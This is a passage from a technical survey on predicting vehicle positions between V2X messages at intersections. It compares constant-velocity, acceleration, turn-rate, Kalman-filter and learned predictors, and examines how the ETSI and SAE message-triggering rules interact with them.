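A predictor that assumes cars will go straight often causes needless warnings. At a live intersection with traffic lights in Chattanooga, Bang and colleagues' system flagged 783 pairs of vehicles as crossing conflicts within ten minutes. They attribute this partly to their trained predictor, which at first expected braking and turning vehicles to continue straight ahead.

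### Adding acceleration

If braking causes the error, the obvious remedy is to include it:

ŝ = s + vτ + ½âτ²,

where â is the reported or estimated acceleration. For the car that brakes steadily at 4 m/s², a correct â brings the error to zero until the car stops. After that the formula makes the car reverse. At 4 s it gives 40 − 32 = 8 m, although the car has been standing at 12.5 m since 2.5 s. *Microsimulation of Energy and Flow Effects from Optimal Automated Driving* (2019) avoids this by limiting the predicted speed to a range between a minimum and a maximum. With a minimum of zero, the predicted car stops and stays put.

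If the true acceleration is a, the prediction error is ½|â − a|τ² with the acceleration term and ½|a|τ² without it. The term therefore helps exactly when the error in â is smaller than the acceleration itself. For a car moving at constant speed, any error in â makes the prediction worse. The message age τ cancels out of this comparison, but a single reading becomes less accurate as it ages because drivers change how hard they brake. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 10 m/s, for example, stops after 2.5 s and can't keep decelerating.

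*SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that avoids moving obstacles. It estimates an obstacle's acceleration to track it while it stops or turns, but leaves the acceleration out when predicting where the obstacle will go. An error δv in the speed shifts the prediction by δv·t after t seconds, whereas an error δa in the acceleration shifts it by ½δa·t². δa can be large because the tracker measures only positions and has to infer the acceleration from them.

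Measurement noise grows quickly when speed and acceleration are calculated from positions. If each measured position has an independent error of 5 cm and measurements are 0.1 s apart, a speed calculated from two successive positions has a typical error of √2 × 0.05/0.1 = 0.7 m/s. An acceleration calculated from three has a typical error of √6 × 0.05/0.1² = 12 m/s², three times the deceleration of the hard braking it is supposed to detect. After 1 s, the speed error adds 0.7 m to the error in predicted position, and the acceleration error adds 6 m.

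Measurements further apart give a calmer estimate, which leads to an odd result. Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026), in *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, predicted 6 s of movement in 24,984 recorded traffic scenes from US cities. They calculated velocity from the last two positions and acceleration from the last three, and averaged the distance between predicted and true positions over the 6 s:

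| Positions per second | Constant velocity | Constant acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.40 m | 10.24 m |
| 5 | 4.47 m | 8.05 m |
| 2 | 4.71 m | 6.68 m |
| 1 | 5.09 m | 5.98 m |

Constant-acceleration prediction improved as the data became sparser. Gadzhiev and Morochko explain that calculating acceleration divides position errors by the square of the time step, so a step ten times longer reduces their effect a hundredfold. The prediction errors are much larger than a receiver would face between messages, because 6 s is far longer than a normal message age.

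Averaging the velocity over a long period does not solve the problem. For the vehicles in their validation data, using the average velocity of the previous 5 s raised the error of constant-velocity prediction from 4.65 to 8.35 m. A car that has been slowing at 2 m/s² for 5 s has an average speed 5 m/s above its current speed, so a prediction based on the average puts the car too far ahead.

Bang and colleagues also found constant velocity more accurate than constant acceleration at three real intersections, over 2.4 s with positions sampled five times a second. The average error was 1.8 to 2.4 m for constant velocity and 4.4 to 5.3 m for constant acceleration. By the end of the 2.4 s, the error for constant acceleration was about three times that for constant velocity. Both were much less accurate on turns.

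Other studies favour constant acceleration, and their results differ mainly because of where the acceleration comes from. Baghbahari and Hajiakhoond (2018), in *Evaluation of estimation approaches on the quality and robustness*, simulated collision warnings for one car following another in 100 scenarios, some of them crashes or near-crashes. The leading car's messages included its acceleration, and the receiver had to predict the car's motion only when messages were lost. Constant acceleration gave more accurate warnings than constant velocity.

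*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) also uses it for simulated motorway traffic, where the current acceleration is directly available. Over up to five prediction steps, the method beat a model in which each driver reacts to the vehicle ahead. In the 2019 microsimulation study, which also covers car-following, assuming constant velocity led to a much higher risk of collision.

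A neighbour's braking also matters most when one car follows another closely. For a crossing, these results suggest using the acceleration if the sender measures it and the gap is short, and leaving it out if the receiver would have to derive it from noisy positions. The ETSI draft lists longitudinal acceleration as a field in a state message, so a receiver in Europe may not have to derive it.

### Adding a turn rate

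The constant-turn-rate model keeps the speed fixed and lets the heading change by ω radians per second. *Maritime Vessel Tracking* gives the resulting position as

x̂ = x + (v/ω)[sin(ψ + ωτ) − sin ψ],
ŷ = y + (v/ω)[cos ψ − cos(ψ + ωτ)].

As ω approaches zero, these become the constant-velocity formulas. *Observable dynamics and coordinate systems for automotive target tracking* (2010) compares the motion to that of an upright disk rolling on a flat surface. The approximation works for wheeled vehicles as long as they don't slide sideways.

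With ω = 0.5, the model reproduces the 12 m turn exactly without a map, but it helps only while the car is in the turn. Before the car starts to steer, ω is zero and the model predicts a straight path. A message sent just before the car straightens out of the turn still contains the old turn rate, so the model predicts that the car will keep turning. That prediction is 1.5 m off after 1 s, the same error as the straight-line prediction had inside the turn. Predicting along the lane avoids both errors, provided the route is right.

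Using the turn rate also amplifies noise. An error δω in the turn rate moves the predicted position sideways by about ½v·δω·τ². If a receiver calculates ω from two headings taken 0.1 s apart, each with an error of 1°, the typical error in ω is 0.25 radians per second. For a car driving straight at 10 m/s, that puts the predicted position 1.2 m to the side after 1 s.

Even perfect switching between these models would have limited benefit over long periods. *Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving with a Lane Heading Auxiliary Loss* (2020) compares constant velocity with an "oracle" that picks, in hindsight, the most accurate of four models, each holding either speed or acceleration constant and either heading or turn rate constant. Over 6 s, the oracle's average error was 3.69 m, only a fifth less than the 4.61 m for constant velocity alone. The remaining error comes from drivers doing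 things in those 6 s that none of the four models can represent.

### The Kalman filter

A Kalman filter combines a motion model with noisy measurements and keeps track of how uncertain the result is. It works in two steps:

1. **Predict.** Move the previous estimate forward with the motion model, for instance constant velocity, and increase its uncertainty to allow for braking or steering.
2. **Update.** When a measurement arrives, move the estimate part of the way towards it. The fraction, called the gain, is K = P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction and R that of the measurement.

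Suppose the filter predicts that B is driving at 10 m/s, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, and a message reports 9 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. The gain is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 m/s. Its standard deviation is 0.45 m/s, slightly lower than the message's. The filter has removed a fifth of the reported drop, which helps if the drop was noise but leaves the estimate 0.2 m/s too high if B had begun to brake and the message was right.

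A late message describes the past, so the receiver can't simply merge it with its estimate of the present. In *Decoupled Delay Compensation*, Mednikov and Gal (2026) built a filter for policies trained without delays. The filter corrects its estimate for the time the neighbour sent the message, then predicts forward to the present. It saves the corrected past estimate as the starting point for the next message, so forward-prediction errors don't accumulate.

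Between messages, a Kalman filter has no new measurements, so it predicts using only its motion model. It can then outperform that model used alone only by starting from a better estimate. Valiente, Raftari and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Target Classification with Hybrid Gaussian Process prediction for Cooperative Vehicle Safety*, compared plain constant acceleration with a Kalman filter based on the same motion model on 50 recorded trips. With 10% of messages lost, the 95th-percentile position error was 0.05 m for constant acceleration and 0.06 m for the filter. With 90% lost, it was 3.03 m for constant acceleration and 2.78 m for the filter.

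The filter helped slightly when the gaps were long and did not help when they were short. Both methods had zero error when no messages were lost, which suggests that the recorded positions served as the truth. If so, the comparison does not measure any benefit from the filter correcting errors in those positions. Baghbahari and Hajiakhoond found a similar pattern in warning accuracy. The filter was less accurate than constant acceleration at low loss rates and slightly more accurate at high ones.

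How much a filter helps also depends on whether its motion model fits the actual motion. Mednikov and Gal compared a simple kinematic Kalman filter with one that used a learned motion model, on simulated multi-agent tasks without cars. The two did equally well when agents guided an object together, a task with simple motion. The simple filter failed for a jointed arm and a walking robot, whose joints affect each other's movements. Without the filter's update step, the learned model did about as well as the full filter when observations were exact, but in most tasks it fell behind as noise increased, most of all for the walking robot.

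## Why constant velocity is usually a good enough guess between messages

A Kalman filter or a learned model can improve on constant velocity, but between two messages there is often little left to improve. The case that constant velocity is good enough for coordinating a crossing has five premises:

1. Messages are a few tenths of a second old, and a car needs longer than that to change its speed much.
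2. Lanes fix the route, so only a car's progress along its route is uncertain.
3. The decision depends on which car arrives first and by how much, so an error smaller than the gap does not change it.
4. Each new message replaces the estimate before the error has built up.
5. Training rewards progress and smooth driving, so trained cars drive steadily and are easy to predict.

The first four hold up fairly well, with exceptions, but the fifth is still mostly a guess. The whole argument is about estimating where a neighbour is now. Constant velocity is much worse at forecasting where the neighbour will be several seconds later, when the crossing ends.

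### Little changes in a few tenths of a second

*Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues, 2022) compared constant velocity with two neural networks on recordings of city traffic from the self-driving company Waymo. When predicting vehicles' positions 0.1 s ahead, constant velocity was off by 3.4 cm on average, and the networks by 3.8 and 5.1 cm. A learned model therefore offers no advantage when the last message is only 0.1 s old.

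The next separately listed error for constant velocity is 0.84 m, at 1.1 s. A steady acceleration of 1.4 m/s² would cause the same error, and would cause errors of about 6 cm at 0.3 s and 17 cm at 0.5 s. These figures roughly estimate the errors between the two listed times. In average driving, even a perfect predictor could not improve on constant velocity by much more than that. Braking at 4 m/s² makes these errors about three times as large.

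*Fresh, Not Full* (2026) seems to contradict this. It studied a receiver that combines its own sensor data with features from another sender. Data that was eight frames old lowered a strict measure of detection accuracy by 7.1 points, and a delay of just one frame lowered it by 3.8. The first fraction of a second therefore seems to be the most harmful part of the delay.

But the receiver in this test held the last state, leaving the old features where they were. The strict measure counts a detection as correct only if the predicted and true outlines of the car overlap by at least 70%. A 4.5 m car falls below that threshold once its outline is 0.8 m out of place, and at 10 m/s it drives that far in 0.08 s. One stale frame may therefore turn a correct detection of a moving car into a miss, and further delay cannot add another miss for that detection. Constant-velocity prediction would misplace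 a hard-braking car by only 2 cm after 0.1 s.

A more serious objection is that the reported speed also goes out of date. Suppose a message from 0.3 s ago puts car B 45 m from the conflict zone at 10 m/s, but B has been braking at 4 m/s² ever since. Constant-velocity prediction puts B 42 m away and due in 4.2 s. B is actually 42.2 m away and has slowed to 8.8 m/s, so it will take 4.8 s to arrive even if it stops braking now. Nearly all of that 0.6 s error comes from the old speed.

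Speed errors like this one affect the predicted arrival time most when B is far away, while newer messages can still correct it. If B had been 10 m from the zone, the same speed error would have made the arrival time wrong by only 0.12 s.

### Lanes fix the route

A vehicle at an intersection has only a few legal paths. *Implicit Multiagent Coordination at Unsignalized Intersections via Multimodal Inference* (Mavrogiannis, DeCastro and Srinivasa, 2020) used this to coordinate up to four simulated cars without messages. Each car could see where the others were but not where they were going. With three other cars and three possible routes for each, it had 27 combinations of routes to consider. For each combination, it simulated all the cars moving along their routes at constant speed, trying a low and a high speed for each car.

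Even when a vehicle's route is known, its speed is uncertain, which matters a lot over several seconds. In the Waymo data, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues found that the final error of constant-velocity prediction, averaged over all the times they tested, was 8.4 m for vehicles on straight paths and 7.3 m for the others. This is the reverse of what one would expect, probably because vehicles on straight roads drive faster, so a change of speed moves them further from the prediction.

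Turns are still hard to predict if the receiver doesn't know the route. Bang and colleagues point out that turning vehicles are involved in the main types of conflict at intersections. To help the receiver predict a turn, a CAV can send its intended direction.

Zhu, Khan and Cremers (2023), in *Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction at Intersections using State and Intention Information*, tested how far such information goes. Their neural network receives each vehicle's position, its heading and whether it intends to turn left, turn right or go straight. It receives no speed and no past positions. The network combines this information across all vehicles and predicts a path for each. They trained it on drone recordings of two German intersections and compared it with a network that used past movement instead of the intended direction:

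| Average position error | Bendplatz | Frankenburg |
|---|---|---|
| Past movement, no intended direction | 3.80 m | 2.19 m |
| Intended direction, other vehicles ignored | 1.34 m | 1.96 m |
| Intended direction and other vehicles | 1.10 m | 1.85 m |

Using the intended direction seems to have helped a great deal at one intersection and only slightly at the other. However, the network that used past movement also had a different design, which may explain part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues did not test constant velocity, so we can't tell from their results whether a network is needed once the route is known.

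They also used the predicted paths to drive cars in a simulator. Cars with a network that took other vehicles into account drove about four times as far between collisions as cars with a similar network that ignored them, so an intended direction does not replace information about where the other cars are. Many of the crashes without this information happened before the intersection, where a car on the minor road would stop and never start again, and the cars behind drove into it.

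Human drivers do not broadcast their routes, so if an HV could still turn or go straight, the receiver has to consider both paths until the driver begins to turn.

### Small errors rarely change the order

Two cars whose paths cross once can pass in only two orders, and four cars that all conflict with each other can pass in 24. The cars can move in far more ways than that. For four cars over ten time steps, Mavrogiannis and colleagues count about 3 × 10⁴¹ combinations of trajectories, but at most 7,777 patterns of who passes whom in a typical case.

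They then tested whether planning in terms of these patterns helps. In one version, each car chose the speed that made it clearest which pattern would happen. In the other, each car tried to reduce its uncertainty about the exact trajectories. Both versions used the same constant-speed projections. Planning with patterns reduced collisions by 95% with two cars, 65% with three and 66% with four, although the cars took longer to cross.

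Better prediction can't explain the difference, because the cars with the pattern-based planner used the same rough predictions to settle the order earlier. However, the simulation suited constant-speed prediction, since cars kept their speed once they entered the intersection. All cars also had perfect, current knowledge of each other's positions.

A trained policy can work in a similar way. Amiri's policy, for example, reacts mainly to when the crossing car will arrive. If car B brakes hard, a 0.3 s old message puts its position off by at most 0.18 m. At 10 m/s, that error shifts its predicted arrival time by only about 0.02 s. A half-second gap between two cars would leave room for a position error of 5 m at that speed.

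Zhu and colleagues also found that the predictions with the lowest position error did not always have the fewest collisions. At Frankenburg, penalising predicted collisions during training raised the average position error from 1.75 to 1.85 m but lowered the collision rate of the predicted paths from 0.112 to 0.072.

When two cars are due at almost the same moment, the receiver can still tell that one must yield, even though a tiny error in constant-velocity prediction can reverse their predicted order. Two cars due 0.05 s apart, for example, are in conflict whichever comes first. The receiver still lacks a way to decide which car yields, and more exact positions would not solve that, since two identical cars could be due at exactly the same time.

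Prediction errors matter more when one car is due to enter the conflict zone just as another leaves it, because a difference of 0.1 s can determine whether they conflict. A controller can treat such near misses as conflicts, but it then holds back some cars that could have crossed safely. In Fan and colleagues' simulation, a rule that compared arrival times assuming constant speed was safe but slow.

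### New messages replace old errors

Each message resets the error of a constant-velocity prediction to nearly zero. If a car brakes at 4 m/s² and its newest message is never more than 0.1 s old, braking never adds more than 2 cm to the error, however long the car keeps braking. Without new messages, braking would add 8 m in 2 s. Each message also includes the car's lower speed, so the forecast of its arrival time improves as well.

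The constant-velocity guess fails if several messages in a row go missing or if the correction arrives too late to act on. Suppose car A approaches the conflict zone at 10 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², so it needs 12.5 m to stop. Once it is closer than that, it will enter the zone whatever the next message contains. It takes 1.25 s to cover the 12.5 m and another 0.9 s to pass through the zone, and for those 2.15 s its safety depends on what car B does.

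Suppose B is then 26.5 m from the zone, also moving at 10 m/s. At constant velocity, B will arrive after 2.65 s, half a second after A has left. If B instead accelerates at 3 m/s², it will arrive after 2.03 s, while A is still inside. A will receive a message about B's acceleration within a few tenths of a second, but by then A can no longer stop before the zone.

B can still prevent the collision, because it is more than twice its stopping distance from the zone and receives messages from A. The premise therefore holds as long as at least one of the two cars can still react to new information. A human driver receives no messages from A and must see it, which a building at the corner may prevent.

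### Do trained cars drive more steadily?

Repeatedly braking and accelerating slows a car's trip, so training would plausibly reduce it. Fan and colleagues also penalise new stops and slow driving directly, but they do not measure how steadily their trained cars drive. Amiri reports the cars' average speed, which does not show how much their speed varies. A fairly simple test would be to compare the error of constant-velocity prediction at a fixed message age for cars with policies from early and late in training.

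The closest figure Fan and colleagues report concerns intentions. Each CAV broadcasts its choice of Stop or Go, and a separate check can then change that choice if it conflicts with another vehicle. The check changed about 40% of choices early in training but only 20 to 25% by the end, so the broadcasts came to predict the CAVs' actions more reliably.

This improvement suggests that cars become easier to predict when training aims at that. It does not show that rewards for progress and smooth driving have this effect, because Fan and colleagues also rewarded cars when a Go choice passed the check, and trained the policy to imitate the check's decisions. Mavrogiannis and colleagues achieve something similar without training, using a planner that chooses speeds that make the order clear.

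But a learned policy may change speed too abruptly for constant velocity to be a good guess. Amiri's policy can switch from accelerating at 3 m/s² to braking at 4 m/s² in consecutive steps, and Cederle and colleagues' cars choose between target speeds of 0 and 15 m/s. A policy rewarded for speed might learn to drive fast and brake late.

If a car can't accelerate or brake at more than 4 m/s², a constant-velocity prediction of its position along its lane is off by at most 0.18 m after 0.3 s, however erratically it drives. This limit comes from what the car can physically do, so it also applies to a badly trained policy.

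### Forecasting a whole crossing

The same limit is 18 m after 3 s, which is too large to be of any use. Over such times, learned models do much better. These are the average errors for vehicles in the Waymo comparison:

| Time ahead | Constant velocity | Network using the vehicle's own past | Network using the map and other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.03 m | 0.05 m | 0.04 m |
| 1.1 s | 0.84 m | 0.44 m | 0.42 m |
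| 3.1 s | 5.66 m | 2.76 m | 2.14 m |
| 5.1 s | 14.14 m | 7.37 m | 5.09 m |
| 7.6 s | 27.32 m | 15.83 m | 10.08 m |

The learned models become more accurate than constant velocity somewhere between 0.1 and 1.1 s, and by 1.1 s their error is half as large. The network in the last column made six predictions, and Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues scored only the closest one, which lowers its measured error. The other network made a single prediction and still had about half the error of constant velocity at 1.1 and 3.1 s.

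These vehicles were harder to predict than most. Waymo had selected them for a prediction contest, partly for their interesting behaviour, and all the selected road users together made up only 7% of trajectories. On the remaining vehicles, constant velocity was more accurate than the network with the map, which had trained only on the selected trajectories. Their average final errors were 1.8 m and 2.3 m. The network that used only a vehicle's past had trained on all trajectories and had the lowest error, 1.1 m.

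The learned model's accuracy also depended on the manoeuvre. For vehicles that were moving and then stopped, the network that used their past positions had an average final error of 1.6 m, compared with 3.7 m for constant velocity. For vehicles that were standing and then set off, both had an error of 2.8 m. A vehicle that is about to stop often slows down first. But a waiting vehicle's past positions do not show when it will set off, which is often the information other vehicles most need at an intersection without traffic lights.

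Studies at intersections show the same general pattern. *A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections* (2021) first predicts what a driver intends to do, then predicts the vehicle's path. It made a new 3 s forecast every half second for 60 recorded vehicles. Its average error was 0.85 m, compared with 1.75 m for predictions that assumed constant speed and heading.

*Trajectory Prediction for Vehicle Conflict Identification at Intersections* (2022) concludes that constant velocity is not well suited to predicting trajectories at intersections. Constant-velocity predictions were off by more than 3 m in position and 11° in heading after 3 s. A neural network had an average error of 0.38 m over its whole forecast, but this is not directly comparable with the 3 m because the average includes the first moments, which are easier to predict.

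*A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* tested longer forecasts on video from a real intersection with traffic lights. The best of its three constant-velocity methods estimated speed from the last second of movement and took its heading from the lane:

| Time ahead | Error, constant velocity | Error, learned model | Close enough, constant velocity | Close enough, learned model |
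|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.96 m | 0.83 m | 72% | 78% |
| 5 s | 2.45 m | 1.28 m | 78% | 87% |
| 10 s | 3.61 m | 2.04 m | 82% | 93% |

A forecast counts as "close enough" if it is off by no more than 1 m two seconds ahead, 2 m five seconds ahead or 4 m ten seconds ahead. The learned model has only a small advantage at 2 s but a large one at 5 s.

Constant velocity does surprisingly well here, with a smaller error after 10 s than it has after 3.1 s in the Waymo table. This is probably partly because cars wait at red lights, and constant velocity is exactly right for a car that stays stopped. The 10 s test also leaves out many fast vehicles, because it includes only those still in view 10 s later. The average error therefore depends heavily on the mix of traffic. Constant velocity may do worse at an intersection without lights, where cars slow down and set off again as gaps appear.

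The prediction error also depends on how speed is measured. Estimating speed from only the last two video frames raised the error at 2 s from 0.96 to 1.16 m. A CAV measures its own speed and sends it, so a receiver of its state messages avoids some of this error.

A learned driving policy chooses an action from the estimated current positions and speeds of the cars. It does not necessarily need an explicit forecast for the rest of the crossing, because training on what tends to follow such situations, including cars braking or setting off, means it can account for likely changes. Constant-velocity prediction therefore only has to estimate the current positions and speeds.

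In practice the two tasks overlap. Amiri's policy receives each neighbour's time to the crossing as an input. Fan and colleagues calculate when two vehicles will occupy the same area by projecting their motion along their routes. These inputs are forecasts that can be badly wrong even when the vehicles' present positions are known almost exactly. A policy can learn to rely less on them, but only if the training traffic includes enough cars that change speed unexpectedly.

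Some systems need an explicit forecast. Bang and colleagues' roadside system calculates the risk of a conflict from a range of possible paths. Constant velocity provides only one path, so they use a learned predictor, which can provide a distribution of paths.

### The missing comparison

The most direct test would run the same trained policy three times on the same traffic, with the same late and lost messages. Between messages, one run would hold each vehicle's last state, one would assume constant velocity and one would use a learned predictor. No intersection study seems to have done this with multi-agent reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from studies that make only part of this comparison or look at a different task.

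Several systems that combine sensor data from different places already use prediction to compensate for short delays. *FFBL-Coop* (2026) sends a drone's detections to a ground vehicle and adds velocity times delay to each reported position. Its tests at delays of 100 and 200 ms all use this correction, so they do not measure how much it helps. *Enhanced Cooperative Perception Through Asynchronous Vehicle to Infrastructure Framework with Delay Mitigation* (2025) describes a roadside camera system that needs 80 to 120 ms to process an image. To make up for this delay, the system predicts each object's path for the next 300 ms in steps of 10 ms.

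*CoopTrack* (2025) tested delayed roadside data with and without a learned correction. Without it, a 500 ms delay reduced detection accuracy by 15.3% and tracking accuracy by 31.8%. With a network that predicted how the delayed features would change, the losses were 3.8% and 6.8%. Constant velocity might have achieved much of this improvement, since it removes most of the error that comes from holding the last reported position for 0.5 s, but *CoopTrack* did not test it. All three systems estimate where objects are and do not decide which car should go.

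Fan and colleagues come closest to testing the effect on driving decisions. When state messages were late or missing, their cars kept using the last valid record of each neighbour. With delays of 30 to 180 ms, or 10 to 50% of messages lost, collision and completion rates hardly changed, but crossing times rose by one to two standard deviations of the normal variation between episodes.

Constant velocity is usually more accurate than holding at these ages, so in the same simulation it would probably be at least as safe and might recover some of the lost time. But collisions were so rare that the test could easily have missed a small increase. In the main evaluation, the 0.10% collision rate was about four vehicles out of 4,050. The cars also kept exchanging their Stop and Go choices normally during this test, which could have prevented collisions that outdated positions would have caused.

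Simulated drivers may also be too easy to predict. Fan and colleagues used the traffic simulator SUMO, and *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* notes that the usual driver models in such simulators assume smooth, rational driving. When Fan and colleagues made most human drivers aggressive and had one of them brake, accelerate or change lanes abruptly every 12 to 22 s, the collision rate in heavy traffic rose from 0.10% to 8.42%. They attribute the increase to manoeuvres that changed a vehicle's arrival time after the policy had made a decision based on its earlier motion. More frequent messages would report such a manoeuvre sooner, but still only after it began.

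## How often vehicles need to send, and to whom

Frequent messages keep each vehicle's estimates of its neighbours current, but vehicles near an intersection share a radio channel. *Interleaved One-shot Semi-Persistent Scheduling for BSM Transmissions in C-V2X Networks* (2021) notes that packet loss rises with the number of vehicles competing for the channel. Beyond some point, sending more often reduces the number of messages that get through.

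One cause is the hidden node problem, which *An Adaptive Broadcasting Strategy for Efficient Dynamic Mapping in Vehicular Networks* (Mason, Giordani and colleagues, 2019) includes in its model. A car listens for other transmissions before sending its own, but it cannot detect a car outside its radio range. Two such cars may transmit at the same time, and their messages then collide at a third car that is within range of both. This can easily happen when two cars are on crossing roads with a building between them.

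### Sending on a fixed clock

In the simplest scheme, each vehicle sends messages at a fixed interval, whatever it is doing. Because the interval is fixed, receivers can detect when a message is missing.

The interval between messages has to be short enough for the hardest manoeuvre. If a car can accelerate or brake at up to *a*, the error of constant-velocity prediction stays within a limit δ as long as the interval is at most √(2δ/*a*). For 4 m/s² and a limit of 0.5 m, the longest interval is 0.5 s, or two messages per second, if every message arrives instantly.

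Cars usually change speed much more gently, so sending at a fixed rate produces messages that receivers don't need. For example, a car that sends ten messages per second sends 300 nearly identical ones during a 30 s wait at the stop line.

### Sending when the prediction fails

A car can avoid most of these messages by working out what its neighbours currently believe about it:

1. The car broadcasts its position, velocity and time of measurement, and keeps a copy.
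2. The car and its receivers all extrapolate from this message at constant velocity, so they all get the same predicted position.
3. The car regularly compares the prediction with its true position.
4. When the two differ by more than a threshold δ, the car broadcasts its new state, and everyone extrapolates from that.

With δ = 0.5 m and a steady acceleration of 2 m/s², the prediction error of ½*a*τ² reaches the threshold after about 0.7 s. If the receivers instead assume that a car moving at 10 m/s stays at its last reported position, their error reaches 0.5 m after 0.05 s, so the car would have to send 20 messages per second.

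| What the car does | Next message due, constant velocity | Next message due, holding |
|---|---|---|
| waits at the stop line | never | never |
| drives steadily at 10 m/s | never | 0.05 s |
| speeds up from 10 m/s at 2 m/s² | 0.71 s | 0.05 s |
| brakes from 10 m/s at 4 m/s² | 0.50 s | 0.05 s |
| turns at 6 m/s on a 12 m radius | 0.58 s | 0.08 s |

A car that brakes from 10 m/s at 2 m/s² stops in 5 s, after travelling 25 m. While braking, it sends seven messages if its receivers assume constant velocity, and 50 if they assume it stays at its last reported position. Halving the threshold δ doubles the number of messages if receivers assume a fixed position, but raises it by only about 40% if they assume constant velocity.

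A receiver's error can grow past the threshold before an update arrives. Suppose the car that is speeding up checks its prediction every 0.1 s. At 0.7 s the error is 0.49 m, just under the threshold, so the car doesn't send until 0.8 s. If the message takes 0.12 s to arrive, the receivers' error reaches 0.85 m. With a threshold of δ = 0.2 m, the car would send at 0.5 s and the error would peak at 0.38 m.

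A position threshold also does little to keep arrival-time forecasts accurate. When the position error reaches δ, the reported speed is already wrong by √(2*a*δ), or 1.4 m/s in this example. For a car 45 m from the conflict zone at 10 m/s, that speed error shifts the predicted arrival by about 0.6 s. Adding a threshold of 0.5 m/s on the speed error would trigger a message after 0.25 s and limit the shift to about 0.2 s.

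Under this scheme, a message from a steadily moving car can be 3 s old and still give its position to within half a metre, so a policy that discards old records would lose good information. But when no new message arrives, other vehicles can't tell whether the car is still moving as predicted or its correction was lost. The usual safeguard is to set a maximum interval after which the car sends a message even if the prediction still holds.

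If the maximum interval between messages is 1 s, a steadily moving car sends half as many messages as it would on the fixed half-second schedule above, and a tenth as many as it would at ten messages per second. The reduction from triggering therefore depends a lot on the fixed rate it replaces.

### The European and US rules

The standards for real vehicles combine triggers with a clock. Under ETSI's *TS 103 900* (2026), a car sends a new cooperative awareness message when it differs from its last one in any of these ways:

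- its heading has changed by more than 4°
- its position has changed by more than 4 m
- its speed has changed by more than 0.5 m/s

Messages must be at least 0.1 s and at most 1 s apart, and the car has to check these conditions at least every 0.1 s.

The car compares its current state with the last state it sent, not with a prediction. The position rule therefore suits a receiver that assumes the car stays at its last reported position. A car moving steadily at 10 m/s reaches the 4 m threshold in 0.4 s and sends about twice a second, although a receiver that assumes constant velocity would need none of these messages.

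The speed and heading rules respond to exactly the changes that constant-velocity prediction misses. With checks every 0.1 s, a car that starts to brake at 4 m/s² sends a message after 0.2 s, when the prediction is 8 cm off. The car turning on a 12 m radius changes its heading by 4° in 0.14 s and also sends after 0.2 s, when the prediction is 6 cm off. Even with the time the message takes to arrive, the prediction errors stay small as long as the channel is free.

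When the channel is busy, congestion control can raise the minimum interval between messages to as much as 1 s. A car braking at 4 m/s² can then be 2 m from its predicted position before it is allowed to send. This is most likely to matter at intersections, where many cars gather and brake.

ETSI also partly allows for lost messages. After a change in movement triggers a message, the car sends up to three more at the same shorter interval. The specification suggests sending more of these repeats near an intersection, so that receivers are more likely to get one.

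The US standard, SAE International's *On-Board System Requirements for V2V Safety Communications* (J2945/1, 2016), is closer to the scheme with a shared prediction. *Joint Age of Information and Self Risk Assessment* (2020) explains that receivers can use constant-velocity prediction under this standard. The tracking error is then the gap between a car's predicted and true locations.

The sender estimates this error from its own last message, allowing for the chance that the message got lost. It decides every 0.1 s whether to send:

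- In a critical event such as hard braking, it sends at once.
- If the estimated tracking error *e* is at least 0.5 m, it sends.
- If *e* is between 0.2 and 0.5 m, it sends with probability 1 − exp(−75(*e* − 0.2)²), where *e* is in metres.
- Otherwise it sends when its regular interval has passed. This is 0.1 s with up to 25 vehicles within 100 m, and grows in proportion to their number up to 0.6 s.

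With the default thresholds and factor of 75, a car transmits with a probability of 53% at an error of 0.3 m and 95% at 0.4 m. The randomness probably helps keep cars that brake together from all transmitting at once.

In light traffic the tracking error hardly matters, because the car sends ten times per second anyway. If a car accelerates at 2 m/s² after its last message has arrived, its tracking error, checked every 0.1 s, first exceeds 0.2 m after 0.5 s. The regular sending interval is longer than 0.5 s only when there are more than 125 vehicles within 100 m. Under the US rule, cars therefore send mostly at regular intervals that lengthen in dense traffic, and the tracking error lets a car send early when the interval has become too long. *Robust and Scalable V2V Safety Communication Based on the SAE J2945/1 Standard* reports that the method kept the channel load in its best range while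 meeting the tracking requirements.

Some cars on European roads, such as the Volkswagens that Bauder et al. studied in 2023, already send cooperative awareness messages. The learned intersection controllers that could use them are still mostly confined to simulation.

Plans can follow the same principle as positions. ETSI lets a car send its predicted path ahead of the usual one-second schedule if the path has changed in a way that could be critical. In 2023, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues proposed two similar rules for manoeuvre coordination messages. One has a vehicle send a new message when it significantly changes its planned trajectory, and the other has it send more often when it detects a safety risk.

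### What triggered messages have achieved

Mason and colleagues used simulated city traffic to compare sending messages at regular intervals with sending them only when the estimated error was large. Each car predicted its own movement and its neighbours' with a type of Kalman filter. Under the error-based method, a car sent a message when the estimated error exceeded a threshold, which rose when the channel became crowded. This method's average position error was more than 10% lower than with periodic sending, and the 95th percentile of the error was more than 20% lower.

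The worst errors improved more, which makes sense because they tend to occur during manoeuvres, when a triggered scheme sends the most messages. However, the filter's motion model included acceleration and turn rate, so the result does not show how much constant-velocity prediction would gain from triggered sending.

Triggered messages have also worked well in platooning, where vehicles follow each other closely in one lane. *Optimized Control-Centric Communication in Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Razzaghpour, Shahram and colleagues, 2023) simulated ten vehicles, each trying to stay 0.6 s behind the one in front. With triggered messages, the average rate fell from 10 to 5.28 messages per second, while the average error in the spacing between vehicles rose only from 0.302 to 0.309 m.

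Each of these vehicles sent a message when its control cost was high, rather than waiting for a prediction to fail. A high control cost means roughly that the vehicle's spacing and speed are far from what they should be. Vehicles at the back of the platoon sent most often, because they had to correct for the errors of those ahead. Between messages, receivers predicted the sender's speed using a Gaussian process (a statistical model) fitted to its last five speeds.

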